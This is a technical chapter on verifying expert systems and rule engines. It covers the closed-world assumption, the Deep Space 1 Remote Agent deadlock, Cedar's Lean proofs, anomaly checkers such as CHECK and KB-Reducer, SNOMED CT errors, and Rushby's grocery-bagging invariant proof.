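Ann has an infection and a recorded allergy. If a doctor asks which drug she should have, the engine uses the erythromycin line, reaches the cut and stops, so the answer is erythromycin. If the doctor asks whether Ann can have penicillin, the erythromycin line doesn't apply, so the engine never reaches the cut. It moves on to the penicillin line, finds that Ann has an infection, and answers "yes".

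This time the inference is valid. The penicillin line, read as a statement, means that anyone with an infection can have penicillin, so Ann can. The programmer knew the statement wasn't true and relied on the cut to stop the engine from reaching that line. Part of the medical knowledge was in the control, where a pharmacist reading the rules would be unlikely to find it.

### Treating the unknown as false

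Programmers often want to write a condition such as "the patient is not allergic to penicillin", but few knowledge bases list what a patient is not allergic to. Engines therefore usually treat whatever they cannot derive as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. In Rushby's example, an engine that cannot deduce that alligators are vegetarians infers that they are not.

Closed-world inference is unsound by the theorem's standard. If A means that the patient is allergic and the knowledge base K does not mention A, then K ⊭ ¬A, because everything in K could be true of an allergic patient. Restoring soundness requires the premise that K contains or implies every true fact of the relevant kind. For the adviser, this premise is W1, that every penicillin allergy is on record. An engine that uses the closed-world assumption relies on W1 even if nobody has written it down.

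Rule 1 avoids this because "No penicillin allergy is on record" is a statement about the record. The engine can check it without assuming anything about the patient, so the reasoning is sound.

The assumption can also create contradictions. Suppose a letter from Ann's previous doctor establishes that she is allergic to penicillin or erythromycin, but not which. The engine can derive neither allergy, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the letter. Rushby cites a theorem that rules this out if the knowledge base is consistent and consists of Horn clauses, which are roughly the kind of rules the simple engine uses and don't allow an "or" in the conclusion. He also agrees with the researcher Allen Ginsberg that anyone who analyses a set of rules has to consider the engine that will run them, because it may not give the rules their standard logical meaning.

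### Remote Agent

NASA met a fault in control code on a spacecraft 60 million miles from Earth. Deep Space 1, which it launched in October 1998, was a probe for trying out new technology. One of the technologies was Remote Agent, a program that could run the spacecraft without instructions from the ground. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe its three components:

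- The planner took the goals of the mission and produced a schedule of activities.
- The executive carried out the schedule by sending commands to the spacecraft's systems.
- The diagnosis component, Livingstone, monitored the spacecraft, detected failures and suggested ways to recover.

If something broke, the executive, which was control code, first tried Livingstone's suggestions. If those failed, it had the planner make a new schedule that allowed for the damage. Livingstone reasoned from models of the spacecraft, which were part of Remote Agent's knowledge base.

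In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues checked part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN. The executive ran many tasks at once, and these could conflict, for example when one task tried to turn a camera on while another tried to turn it off. To prevent this, a task had to lock a property, such as the camera being on, in a table before bringing it about. If a locked property unexpectedly failed, a monitoring process called the daemon was supposed to notice. The team checked two requirements:

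- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked property fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops, either by itself or because the daemon stops it.

SPIN could not read the executive's code, which was about 3,000 lines written in LISP, so the team wrote a 500-line model of it by hand. The model left out whatever was irrelevant to the table and allowed only a few tasks and properties. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about a week, with individual runs taking at most 20 seconds. The team had no proof that the model preserved every error in the code, so the check could have missed some. But all five errors they found in the model were also in the code. One violated the requirement about locks, three violated the requirement about failed properties, and one only made some code run twice. The programmers thought testing would probably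 not have found them.

One of the errors was in the daemon, which repeated three steps:

1. Compare the table with the state of the spacecraft and deal with any discrepancy.
2. Look at a counter to see whether anything has changed in the meantime.
3. If nothing has changed, go to sleep until a signal announces a change.

If a property fails between steps 2 and 3, the signal has no effect because the daemon is still awake. The daemon then goes to sleep and misses the failure. The team suggested making steps 2 and 3 a critical section, a stretch of code during which no other task can run.

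Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning it had achieved 70 per cent of its objectives, but then the ground team noticed that it had not carried out a command. The executive was stuck because two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One of them had checked a counter, found no change and gone to sleep, but the signal it needed had arrived after the check and before it went to sleep. The error was the same as the daemon's, but in another part of the executive.

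More than 300 hours of ground testing had not revealed the error, because it appears only when a signal arrives within a very short interval. The ground team found the cause that day, and on the Friday Remote Agent completed the rest of its objectives in a six-hour run. The programmers also wrote a correction, but they had not tested it enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur, so the mission team decided not to send it.

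The 1997 check missed the error because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. Nobody extended the check to the new code, since the check was meant to try out the method rather than to approve Remote Agent for flight.

Havelund and colleagues wanted to know whether their tools could have caught the fault. They knew that it involved communication between the planner and the executive, but not where it was in the code. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Another group, who did not know what had aroused suspicion, modelled those lines over the weekend, and by Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. People in both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped them a great deal, so the test was not quite blind. It shows that model checking can confirm a suspicion quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the tools would have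 found the error in the whole executive without a hint.

A proof of soundness would not have prevented the deadlock. Soundness is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, and an engine that has stopped still satisfies it because it draws no false conclusions. Remote Agent also needed a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, such as the 1997 requirement that tasks eventually stop when a property fails.

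This work did not check whether Livingstone's models of the spacecraft were right. Charles Pecheur and Reid Simmons checked models for this sort of diagnosis separately, using another model checker called SMV. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, cite this as an advantage of keeping knowledge apart from code. A diagnosis model already leaves out most details, so engineers need to adapt it only slightly before checking, whereas translating the executive had taken weeks.

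However, the model checker compares the model with a list of properties that engineers have written in a formal language, not with the spacecraft. If the engineers put the same false belief about a valve into both the model and the list, the check will succeed, as it did with the mistyped temperature equation.

### Cedar's proved engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has applied proof much more extensively to Cedar, an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Cedar keeps these rules, called policies, separate from the application's code, and an engine checks each user's request against them. In an application for sharing to-do lists, for instance, a "permit" policy lets people do anything with lists they own, and a "forbid" policy prevents interns from creating lists. The engine allows a request if it satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy.

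Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how they wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved seven properties of it:

- **Forbid overrides permit.** If a request satisfies any forbid policy, the engine denies it.
- **Default deny.** If a request satisfies no permit policy, the engine denies it.
- **Explicit allow.** If the engine allows a request, the request satisfied some permit policy.
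- **Order independence.** The decision does not depend on the order in which the engine evaluates the policies, or on duplicates among them.
- **Sound slicing.** To save time, the engine looks only at policies that might be relevant to a request, and its decision is the same as if it had looked at all of them.
- **Validation soundness.** If Cedar's validator, which checks policies before anyone uses them, accepts a policy, then evaluating the policy never causes a type error, such as an attempt to test whether one user is numerically less than another.
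- **Termination.** The engine and the validator always finish.

The adviser lost order independence when the pharmacist added Rule 3. Cedar has it because a policy cannot add facts for other policies to use. The engine evaluates every policy against the same request and data, then combines the results.

Validation soundness matters because the engine ignores any policy that causes an error. If someone writing a forbid policy misspells "owner" as "pwner", the engine skips the policy and may allow a request that the writer meant to block. The validator catches the mistake by comparing the policy with a schema, a description of the data that the application uses. The soundness proof takes up 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof, and AWS put the work at 18 person-days. While attempting the proofs, the team found four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever.

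These theorems are about the Lean model, which has about 1,700 lines. AWS's customers use a separate Rust version with nearly 16,000 lines. The team didn't run the Lean version instead because few programmers know Lean, and they didn't verify the Rust code directly because the tools for doing so were not yet good enough. To check that the two versions agree, a program generates millions of random policies, requests and data every day, runs both versions on them and reports any disagreement. Where no model exists, as for the code that reads the text of a policy, the program tests properties of the Rust code directly.

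By 2024 these tests had found 21 bugs. At least one was in the model rather than the Rust code: the model wrongly rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. In another case, the model and the Rust code gave different lengths for the same piece of text because they were counting different things. The designers concluded that the text-length feature would confuse users too, and removed it.

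Disselkoen and colleagues also list bugs that the tests missed. The most worrying was in the Rust version of "in", the operator that checks, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. Many policies depend on it, but the tests never generated a case that exposed the error. The team has fixed the bug, but it shows that the evidence for the Rust code is much weaker than the evidence for the model.

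### Cedar in 2026

AWS has since extended the proofs from the engine to tools that analyse policies. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) verified five analyses, including checks of whether a set of policies denies every request and whether two sets allow exactly the same requests. Each analysis turns the policies into formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample among possible requests. Torlak proved that the analyses give no false reassurance and raise no false alarms, provided the solver is correct. AWS runs a Rust version of this service too, and tests it daily against the Lean version.

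The proofs for the analysis framework run to more than 21,000 lines and took about 500 hours. Maintaining them has taken less effort. When Cedar gained a data type for dates and times, a developer who was new to Lean updated the framework and its proofs in eight days. The Cedar proofs also do not depend on a single proof checker, since Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists at least six programs that accept them.

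The security flaws reported in summer 2026 were in code around the engine. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes data that could change type on the way from a Java program to the Rust engine. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) describes a web application component that an attacker could bypass by manipulating a web address. The bugs in the verified distributed systems were likewise at the boundaries of the proofs.

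People who write policies still have to get them right. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing site with a single policy that lets users see their own photos and any public image. For readability, a developer splits it into three policies that together look equivalent. One permits owners to see their photos, one permits everybody to see images, and one forbids access to private photos. Owners can no longer see their own private photos, because a forbid policy overrides every permit policy. The engine would enforce the new policies as written, including the mistake. The analysis tool reports that they allow less than the old one, so the developer can correct them.

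The tool works here because the old policy serves as a specification. If the old policy had let strangers see private photos, an equivalent rewrite would too, and the tool would report no difference. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers and found possible mistakes in three of them, such as a policy that had no effect because another already covered it. A program can detect that a policy is redundant, but not whether the person who wrote it meant it to do something else.

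### The adviser on a proved engine

One of the assumptions in our proof about the antibiotic adviser is that the engine fires a rule only when the rule's conditions hold. Proving the engine correct would remove that assumption, but we would still have to repeat the proof about the adviser after every change to the rules.

An engine that works like Cedar's could also remove some of this work. Suppose the hospital treats each prescription as a request and has a policy that forbids penicillin for any patient with a recorded allergy. Because a forbid policy overrides any permit policy, the engine will deny such a request whatever permit policies doctors add later. Nobody has to prove this again as long as the forbid policy stays in place and the validator accepts it. This doesn't help with the adviser's other requirement, that every patient with a bacterial infection gets an antibiotic. The engine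 denies any request that no policy permits, so each change to the policies could leave some patient without a drug.

The hospital would also have to decide what to do when the allergy field is blank. It could write the policy in either of these ways:

- Forbid penicillin if the record lists a penicillin allergy.
- Forbid penicillin unless the record states that the patient has no penicillin allergy.

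The validator could accept both versions of the rule, and the engine would apply either one correctly. They differ only for patients whose allergy field is blank, who could get penicillin under the "if" version but not under the "unless" version. To choose between them, the hospital needs to know whether its nurses leave the field blank because a patient has no allergies or because they forgot to ask.

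## Checking a knowledge base for contradictions, redundancy and gaps

An engine that has been proved correct will still apply bad rules exactly as written. A program can find some of these rules without any knowledge of medicine by comparing the rules with each other. It looks for anomalies, which are patterns that suggest an error, such as two rules that give opposite advice about the same patient.

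Rushby describes an anomaly as an apparent conflict between two indications of what a programmer meant. If a programmer declares that a variable holds whole numbers and then stores text in it, a compiler can report the conflict. Rule languages of the 1980s had little of this repetition of intent. Almost any set of correctly typed rules could be the knowledge base someone intended, so a checker had to look for patterns across the rules.

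TEIRESIAS was an early program that worked with MYCIN, an expert system that advised on infections. It checked new rules against patterns in the existing ones. For example, every existing rule that mentioned two particular attributes might also mention the patient's age. If a doctor then added a rule with those attributes but not age, TEIRESIAS would prompt her to choose whether to include age. Later checkers mostly looked for a fixed list of patterns that would be suspicious in any subject.

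### The main kinds of anomaly

Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, gave these patterns exact definitions in logic. In plainer words, the main ones are:

- Conflict: the rules draw incompatible conclusions from the same input. "If the patient has an infection, recommend penicillin" conflicts with "If the patient has an infection, do not recommend penicillin."
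- Redundancy: removing a rule would not change any final conclusion. "Professors are graduates" is redundant if the knowledge base also has "Professors have doctorates" and "People with doctorates are graduates."
- Subsumption: one rule is a special case of another. "If the patient has an infection and a fever, recommend penicillin" adds nothing to "If the patient has an infection, recommend penicillin."
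- Circularity: a chain of rules leads back to its start. "Graduates have degrees" and "People with degrees are graduates" form such a chain.
- Unreachable conclusion: a rule's conclusion is not one of the program's answers, and no other rule uses it. A rule that recommends "penicilin" has this problem if the program's list of drugs contains only "penicillin".
- Missing rule: some possible input leads to no answer. "Small items have a low cost" and "Large items have a high cost" leave out medium ones.

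The name "unreachable" comes from engines that work backwards from a goal, because they would never reach such a rule. Other rules can never fire, such as one that applies only to people who are both undergraduates and graduate students.

A checker needs help to recognise that last example, because it can detect that "male" excludes "not male" but not that "male" excludes "pregnant", as in the case of Morell's Joe. Preece and colleagues therefore ask experts in the subject to list combinations that cannot occur. The checker then ignores impossible inputs, and it reports a conflict if the rules derive an impossible combination from a possible input. The experts do not have to think of every combination in advance, because the first run of the checker often reveals some that they forgot.

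An anomaly is not always an error. A programmer may deliberately write both a specific rule and a more general one, relying on the engine to try the specific rule first. Preece and colleagues would still have the checker report the pair, because someone may later move the rules to an engine that tries them in a different order. A redundant rule may also be a deliberate shortcut that saves the engine some steps, but someone may later correct the longer chain of rules and forget to update the shortcut.

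Sometimes the anomaly results from a different mistake. In the subsumption example, whoever wrote the general rule may have meant to write "If the patient has an infection *and no penicillin allergy*". The obvious fix, deleting the redundant rule about fever, would clear the warning but leave the dangerous general rule in place.

### Comparing rules in pairs

Researchers at Stanford wrote what is generally thought to be the first checker of this sort in 1982, for ONCOCIN, an expert system for cancer treatment. The checker grouped the rules by the attribute that they set. For each group it made a table with a row for every rule and a column for every attribute in the rules' conditions. The table for the antibiotic adviser, without the pharmacist's Rule 3, would be:

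| Rule | Infection | Allergy on record | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | penicillin |
| 2 | yes | yes | erythromycin |

The two rows differ in the allergy column, so no patient can match both. If an editor deleted the allergy condition from Rule 1, that entry would become a dash, meaning "any value", and Rule 1 would match every patient that Rule 2 matches. The checker would then report a conflict because the drugs differ. If the drugs were the same, it would report subsumption.

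To find missing rules, the checker went through every combination of values and looked for a row that covered it. It assumed that every combination needed a rule. For the adviser, it would report the two combinations in which the patient has no infection, but a doctor would dismiss both because such a patient doesn't need an antibiotic.

CHECK, which Lockheed built a few years later for its own expert systems, extended this approach. It compared the conditions of each pair of rules and recorded in a table whether they were the same, different or in conflict, or whether one set contained the other. It then did the same for the conclusions. For instance, if two rules had the same conclusion and one set of conditions contained the other, CHECK reported subsumption. A second table recorded which rules' conclusions appeared in other rules' conditions, and CHECK searched it for loops.

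Comparing pairs is cheap. A knowledge base with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 rules. But a contradiction can involve more than two rules, as Rushby illustrates with this set, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

- P ∨ Q → A
- Q ∨ R → B
- A ∧ B → T
- A → D
- B → ¬D

Suppose that Q is true. The first rule then gives A and the second gives B. The fourth rule derives D from A, and the fifth derives ¬D from B, so the program concludes both D and its opposite. CHECK would find nothing wrong. Only the last two rules have opposite conclusions, and their conditions, A and B, are different. It is impossible to tell from those two rules alone that A and B can be true together, because that depends on the first two.

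### Tracing conclusions back to the inputs

The researchers Bellman and Walter devised a test that takes whole chains of rules into account. They explained it through several pages of Boolean algebra, and Rushby restated it more simply in terms of logical formulas:

1. For each value that an attribute can have, join the conditions of all the rules that assign this value with "or". If a condition is itself the conclusion of other rules, replace it with their conditions, until the formula mentions only inputs.
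2. For each pair of incompatible values, join their two formulas with "and". If any possible input makes the result true, the rules conflict.
3. Join the formulas for all the attribute's values with "or". If any possible input makes the result false, the rules have a gap there.

In the five-rule example, the program concludes D if P ∨ Q is true and ¬D if Q ∨ R is true. The second step therefore asks whether any input satisfies

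(P ∨ Q) ∧ (Q ∨ R).

Q alone produces the contradiction that Rushby points out. P and R together, without Q, also produce it. The third step shows that the rules don't determine whether D is true when P, Q and R are all false. This is a mistake only if the program is supposed to settle D in every case.

One of Bellman and Walter's own examples involves numbers. An attribute called variable 418 can be high, medium or false. Its value depends on a yes-or-no condition, A, and on a whole number, v. After the first step, the rules amount to this:

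| Value of variable 418 | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| high | v ≥ 35, or 10 < v < 35 | v > 20 |
| medium | never | 6 < v ≤ 20 |
| false | v ≤ 10 | v < 6 |

The ranges for different values do not overlap, so the rules do not conflict. If A is true, the rules cover every number, giving false for 10 or less and high for anything above 10. If A is false, they give high for numbers above 20, medium for numbers from 7 to 20, and false for numbers below 6, but they give no value for 6.

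Rushby typed the joined formula into a theorem prover, which failed to prove that it was always true. When he changed "v < 6" to "v ≤ 6", the prover succeeded in a couple of seconds. That correction is plausible, but the prover would also accept closing the gap by changing "6 < v" to "6 ≤ v" in the medium row. Someone has to know what variable 418 stands for to decide whether 6 should count as medium or false.

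Allen Ginsberg's KB-Reducer, which he developed at Bell Laboratories in 1987, automated a similar analysis. It starts with the rules that depend only on inputs and works towards the final conclusions. For each conclusion, it records the smallest sets of inputs that lead to it. Preece and colleagues give an example about a university, which includes these two rules:

- If someone is a member of the university and is enrolled, they are a student.
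- If someone is a member of the university and teaches, they are staff.

The experts have declared that nobody can be both a student and staff. KB-Reducer combines the inputs that lead to these two conclusions and gets a university member who is enrolled and teaches. Nobody has declared this combination impossible, so the program reports a potential contradiction. The rules may be wrong, or the experts' declaration may be, since many universities have doctoral students who teach.

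### Consistent in logic, contradictory when run

In logic, a set of statements is consistent if some situation makes all of them true. That is too weak a test for a knowledge base, as another of Rushby's examples, which he takes from Ginsberg, makes clear:

- If p, then q.
- If p and r, then not q.

Both rules are true whenever p is false, so they are logically consistent. But if a user enters p and r as facts, an engine that fires both rules will conclude q and not q.

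The difference is easier to see if p means "the patient has an infection", r means "the patient has a penicillin allergy" and q means "penicillin is suitable". If both rules are true, nobody has both an infection and a penicillin allergy, because penicillin would be both suitable and unsuitable for that person. That conclusion is acceptable in logic but not in a hospital, where some patients will have both.

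So the useful check is whether the rules stay consistent when the engine adds the facts of a case. Let K be the knowledge base and E a set of inputs that could occur. Preece and colleagues in effect define K as containing a conflict if there is some E for which K and E together lead to an impossible combination of conclusions. The two rules above pass this test if experts declare that p and r cannot occur together, and fail it otherwise.

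Passing or failing also depends on the engine. One that always tries the more specific rule first, and stops there, would tell the allergic patient that penicillin is unsuitable and never reach the other rule. (CHECK would have missed this pair for a worse reason. It reported a conflict only when two rules had identical conditions, whereas the older ONCOCIN checker also caught pairs in which one rule's conditions included the other's.)

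Rushby complained that none of the checks available in 1988 had a formal definition of "consistency" or "completeness". He thought this vagueness explained many of their weaknesses. Preece and colleagues supplied definitions four years later, but only for knowledge bases whose rules have a clear meaning in logic, and not for rules that delete facts or whose results depend on their order.

### What checking costs

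Preece and colleagues divide the checks into three groups by running time. The fastest look for errors such as misspelt conclusions and missing values, and take time proportional to the number of rules. Comparing pairs of rules takes time proportional to the square of that number. Following every chain of rules back to the inputs can take exponential time, so each additional input may multiply the work.

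KB-Reducer treats each input as true, false or irrelevant, so n inputs allow up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg argued that people would rarely write rules that distinguish so many cases, and experience supports this. KB-Reducer checked a knowledge base of 570 rules by generating 35,000 combinations, though this took ten hours on a computer of the time. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* reports that Boeing analysed seven of its own systems with a later version and never encountered the worst case, but its developers still found that the tool needed a great deal of computation.

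A better algorithm is unlikely to eliminate the worst case. The second step of Bellman and Walter's test is to determine whether any input satisfies a formula, which is known as the satisfiability problem. Every known method for solving it takes exponential time on some formulas, even when all the inputs are yes-or-no facts.

COVER, a checker that Preece and his colleagues built, saves time by limiting its search for missing rules in two ways. It combines attributes only if existing rules already connect them, and once it finds a combination that no rule covers, it does not extend that combination further. For one knowledge base with 144 rules and 49 attributes, each with three possible values, COVER examined about 11,000 combinations. The table method from ONCOCIN would have had to examine 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³. But COVER may miss a gap if no existing rule connects the attributes involved.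 For example, if no rule in the antibiotic adviser mentions the other drugs a patient is taking, COVER will not report that such a rule is missing.

### What no program can decide

Richer rules can make full checking undecidable, which means that no program can be guaranteed to give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Preece and colleagues note that this applies to knowledge bases that use all of first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some" and relations between things. A checker can still find many contradictions in such knowledge bases, but for some of them it may search forever without finding an answer.

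Less powerful languages avoid the problem. The example with variable 418 only compares whole numbers, and a program can always settle such questions, even if the rules also add numbers. But if the rules can multiply unknown numbers by each other, no program can settle every such question.

Recursive rules, whose conclusions can satisfy their own conditions, can also make checking difficult. An example is "A part of a part of an engine is a part of the engine." In the 1990s Alon Levy and Marie-Christine Rousset connected the checking of rules with variables to the database problem of whether every answer to one query must also be an answer to another. A program can decide this for ordinary database rules without recursion, but the problem is undecidable if both queries can use recursive rules.

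Whether a program can carry out a check is a separate question from whether anyone has written a specification. Preece points out that anomaly checks do not need one, because a contradiction is suspicious in a knowledge base built for any purpose. This made them attractive for expert systems, which rarely had specifications. But the checks only examine the rules, not whether the rules are true of the world. More computing power would not help them detect that the adviser's two drug names had been swapped. Even if a hospital specified exactly what it wanted from a set of recursive rules, there might be no program guaranteed to determine whether the rules met that specification.

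### What the checkers found

Checks found problems in systems built for real use. When COVER analysed DISPLAN, a program for planning health care in the British health service, it reported 40 conflicts, 17 gaps, 5 redundancies and 4 circular chains. Lockheed's *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems* (1991) describes a check of a 104-rule NASA program that diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a jet pack for astronauts. The check found four redundant rules and many others that could never fire. The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995) reports that even a pen-and-paper check using its method found errors that the developers and users of a 327-rule road maintenance program had not known about.

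These counts are hard to interpret, since some anomalies are harmless and nobody knows how many errors the checks missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in a working system and counting how many a tool finds. Preece compares several such experiments in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, and their results differ widely.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota planted errors in a 41-rule system for making computer chips. A simple checker found 38 per cent of the errors introduced in the specification, 27 per cent of those in the design and 19 per cent of those in the code. Testing the system against its requirements found 75, 92 and 62 per cent respectively. But the checker compared rules only in pairs, and the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible in industry.

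A study by the American company SAIC was more favourable. Groups of developers and subject experts looked for planted errors in two systems from the nuclear power industry. The groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many errors as the groups without one, took 18 per cent less time and raised half as many false alarms. This is good evidence that a tool helps people who would otherwise read through the rules, but the study did not compare the tools with testing.

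In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet compared a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a testing tool on a 207-rule program that monitored satellite batteries. They prepared three faulty versions of the program, with about 25 errors in each. On each version, the consistency checker found at least 35 per cent of the errors, the testing tool at least 31 per cent and the completeness checker at least 27 per cent. Together they found at least 61 per cent, because each caught errors that the others missed. The completeness checker was especially good at detecting deleted rules. All three were poor at detecting wrong numbers, so they might well have missed a slip such as typing 23 for 32 in the temperature equation.

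The tools also left people with different amounts of work. For each version, the researchers needed about two hours to trace the consistency checker's reports to actual errors, half a day for the completeness checker's reports and two days for the test results. The consistency checker identifies the rule in which it found the anomaly, whereas a failed test shows only that something went wrong in reaching the answer.

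In practice the tools would probably do somewhat worse. The researchers had no access to experts during the study, so they used the original, correct program instead, for instance to decide which anomalies were harmless. A real project has no correct version to consult. The checkers also need information about which facts are incompatible, and this was hard to get. An earlier project had interviewed experts from the European Space Agency twice, for about four hours each time, but learned little of use to the consistency checker, partly because the experts no longer remembered the details.

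Preece concludes that the evidence is too sparse to rank the methods, because the studies used different tools on different kinds of system. He found no data on how well formal proofs find errors in knowledge bases. The simplest checks may be the most useful, since in the systems that COVER analysed, the group of checks that needed the least computation found the largest share of the faults.

### Deriving the rules from a model

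Because such crude checkers could find problems in typical knowledge bases, Rushby thought that there were probably deeper problems they could not find, and that writing rules by hand was an unreliable way to record knowledge. His evidence was Pearce's comparison of two programs that diagnosed faults in a satellite's electrical power system.

For the first program, people wrote 110 rules by hand. A checker similar to CHECK found seven problems in them, and the program correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. For the second, a computer generated 75 rules from a qualitative model, which describes how the power system's components affect each other without giving exact quantities. The checker found no problems in these rules, and the program diagnosed all 14 failures and took half as long to develop.

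| | Hand-written rules | Rules derived from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 110 | 75 |
| Problems found by the checker | 7 | 0 |
| Failures diagnosed correctly | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

The test was small, with only fourteen failures, and they came from a simulator, which may have favoured a program whose rules also came from a model of the satellite. The figures also do not establish that the seven problems caused the four wrong diagnoses. But the comparison supports Rushby's suggestion that engineers should treat generated rules like the output of a compiler and put their effort into checking the model. An engineer who knows the satellite can read a description of how its components are connected more easily than 75 separate rules about symptoms. If the model is wrong, though, the generated rules will contain the same mistake and still be consistent with each other.

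### Large knowledge bases and SNOMED CT

The review article *Validation of knowledge-based systems* (2015) reports that research in the field had fallen drastically over the previous decade. The techniques are still used under other names. The analyses that Torlak verified for Cedar in 2026 work in much the same way as Bellman and Walter's test. Their task is easier, because Cedar's policies do not form chains.

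Medical terminologies have also sustained interest in the subject. SNOMED CT, which hospitals in many countries use to record diagnoses and procedures, defines its concepts in a description logic. Description logics leave out some of what first-order logic can express so that programs can reliably work out which concepts are special cases of others. SNOMED CT has hundreds of thousands of definitions, too many for anyone to review all their consequences by hand.

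In 2007 Franz Baader and colleagues pointed out that SNOMED classified the amputation of a finger as a kind of amputation of the arm. The mistake came from the way the terminology represented parts of the body. Inferring from the part to the whole makes sense for injuries, since an injury to a finger is also an injury to the arm, but not for amputations.

A check for contradictions would not have caught this error, because no statement in the terminology denied that someone who loses a finger loses an arm. Any doctor who saw the conclusion would reject it, but would then have to find which of the many definitions caused it. Baader and colleagues developed a method that finds a smallest set of statements from which an unwanted conclusion follows, but it can be used only after somebody has noticed that the conclusion is wrong.

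## Proving that the rules cannot cause a stated harm

People discovered the mistake about amputated fingers only after seeing the wrong conclusion. But the people responsible for a program can sometimes say in advance which results would be unacceptable, even if they can't say which would be best. They can then try to prove that the rules never produce those results. In 1988 Rushby suggested that formal verification of AI software should mostly aim at this. Full proofs of correctness were too expensive even for most conventional software, and engineers had begun to use proofs to rule out serious failures instead.

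### How well and how badly a program may perform

Rushby first separated service requirements from competency requirements. Service requirements cover such things as the format of inputs and outputs, how fast the program runs and what explanations it offers. He saw no reason to state these less exactly for an expert system than for any other program. Competency requirements cover the part of the job that would otherwise need a skilled person. His example is a requirement to match the factory's experts at diagnosing faults in a machine from the readings of two of its modules. He accepted that requirements like this might have to stay vague.

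He then split competency requirements into two levels. The desired level is how well the program should perform, usually in comparison with human experts. The minimum level is the worst performance allowed, which can sometimes be specified exactly because an unacceptable answer is often easier to define than the best one.

The Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS) shows the difference. It was an expert system from Rushby's institute, SRI, that planned how to load an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. The army would like a nearly optimal plan, but the best load is hard to define, and checking that a plan is the best is harder still. The minimum requirement is much more precise. The aircraft's centre of gravity must stay within fixed limits, even when crews drop cargo by parachute and heavy vehicles have to move around inside the aircraft before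 they leave it.

Programs that classify things are harder to verify. If a program decides whether an approaching aircraft is friendly or hostile, its rules may already contain everything anyone knows about telling the two apart, which leaves no independent standard to prove the rules against. Rushby thought engineers could still write partial requirements, such as that an aircraft whose fire-control radar has locked on to you is hostile, whatever else the evidence suggests. He mentions a claim that, in the Falklands War, British ships' radar failed to classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because their signature identified them as French, and France was an ally. A requirement may also concern the program's internal state, for example that it never classifies a radar track as both a ship and a plane, even for a moment.

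*Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Johnson at NASA's Langley Research Center, includes the two levels in a plan for software on aircraft and spacecraft. Johnson's minimum level lists what a system must and must not do, and rates each requirement by the consequences of breaking it, from loss of life to passengers' discomfort. Developers would prove that the system meets the most critical requirements and leave testing for tuning its performance. One reason was that safety review teams were already wary of AI and become alarmed when tests reveal serious errors. The paper describes a plan, and some of its projects had not yet begun.

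### Grocery bags that must not break

Rushby worked through a small proof to show how this might go. He took three rules from a toy expert system by the AI researcher Patrick Winston, which bags groceries in a supermarket. Apart from a condition that says which step the program has reached, the rules are:

- Large items: put a large item into a bag that is empty or has large items in it, if the bag is not yet full.
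- Medium items: put a medium item into a bag that is empty or has medium items in it, if the bag is not yet full.
- Small items: put a small item into any bag that is not yet full.

The harm to rule out is a broken bag. Rushby supposes that bags may break at 30 lb or more, so the invariant is that every bag weighs less than 30 lb. Testing could not establish this because there are too many possible orders to try. The store sells six products, which gives 6ʳ sequences of r items and about 8 × 10⁷⁷ sequences of up to 100 items.

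The proof needs some facts that the program lacks. Winston's rules use the word "full" without defining it, and his table of products gives their sizes but not their weights. Rushby defined a full bag as one that holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items. He also supposed that a large item weighs at most 4 lb, and a medium or small one at most 2 lb. The proof then goes through the starting state and each rule:

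- At the start, every bag is empty and weighs nothing.
- The large-item rule applies only to a bag with at most 5 large items, which weigh no more than 5 × 4 = 20 lb. Another large item brings the bag to 24 lb at most.
- The medium-item rule applies only to a bag with at most 11 medium items, which weigh no more than 11 × 2 = 22 lb. Another medium item also brings the bag to 24 lb at most.
- The small-item rule applies to any bag that is not full. A bag with 14 small items may weigh 28 lb, and it is not full, so the rule can add another item and bring it to 30 lb.

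The small-item rule therefore breaks the invariant. In general, a failure at this stage may be a false alarm, because the proof considers every bag under 30 lb, including bags that the program might never produce. This failure is real, because a customer who buys fifteen 2 lb jars could get a broken bag. A full bag of these jars would weigh 48 lb. The problem arises because "full" measures space, and a small item takes up a quarter of the space of a large one but may weigh half as much.

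Rushby suggested stronger bags or a stricter rule. If a bag holds L large, M medium and S small items, the small-item rule could have the extra condition

4L + 2M + 2S < 28.

The left side is the most the bag can weigh, so the bag still weighs less than 30 lb after another 2 lb is added, and all three rules now preserve the invariant.

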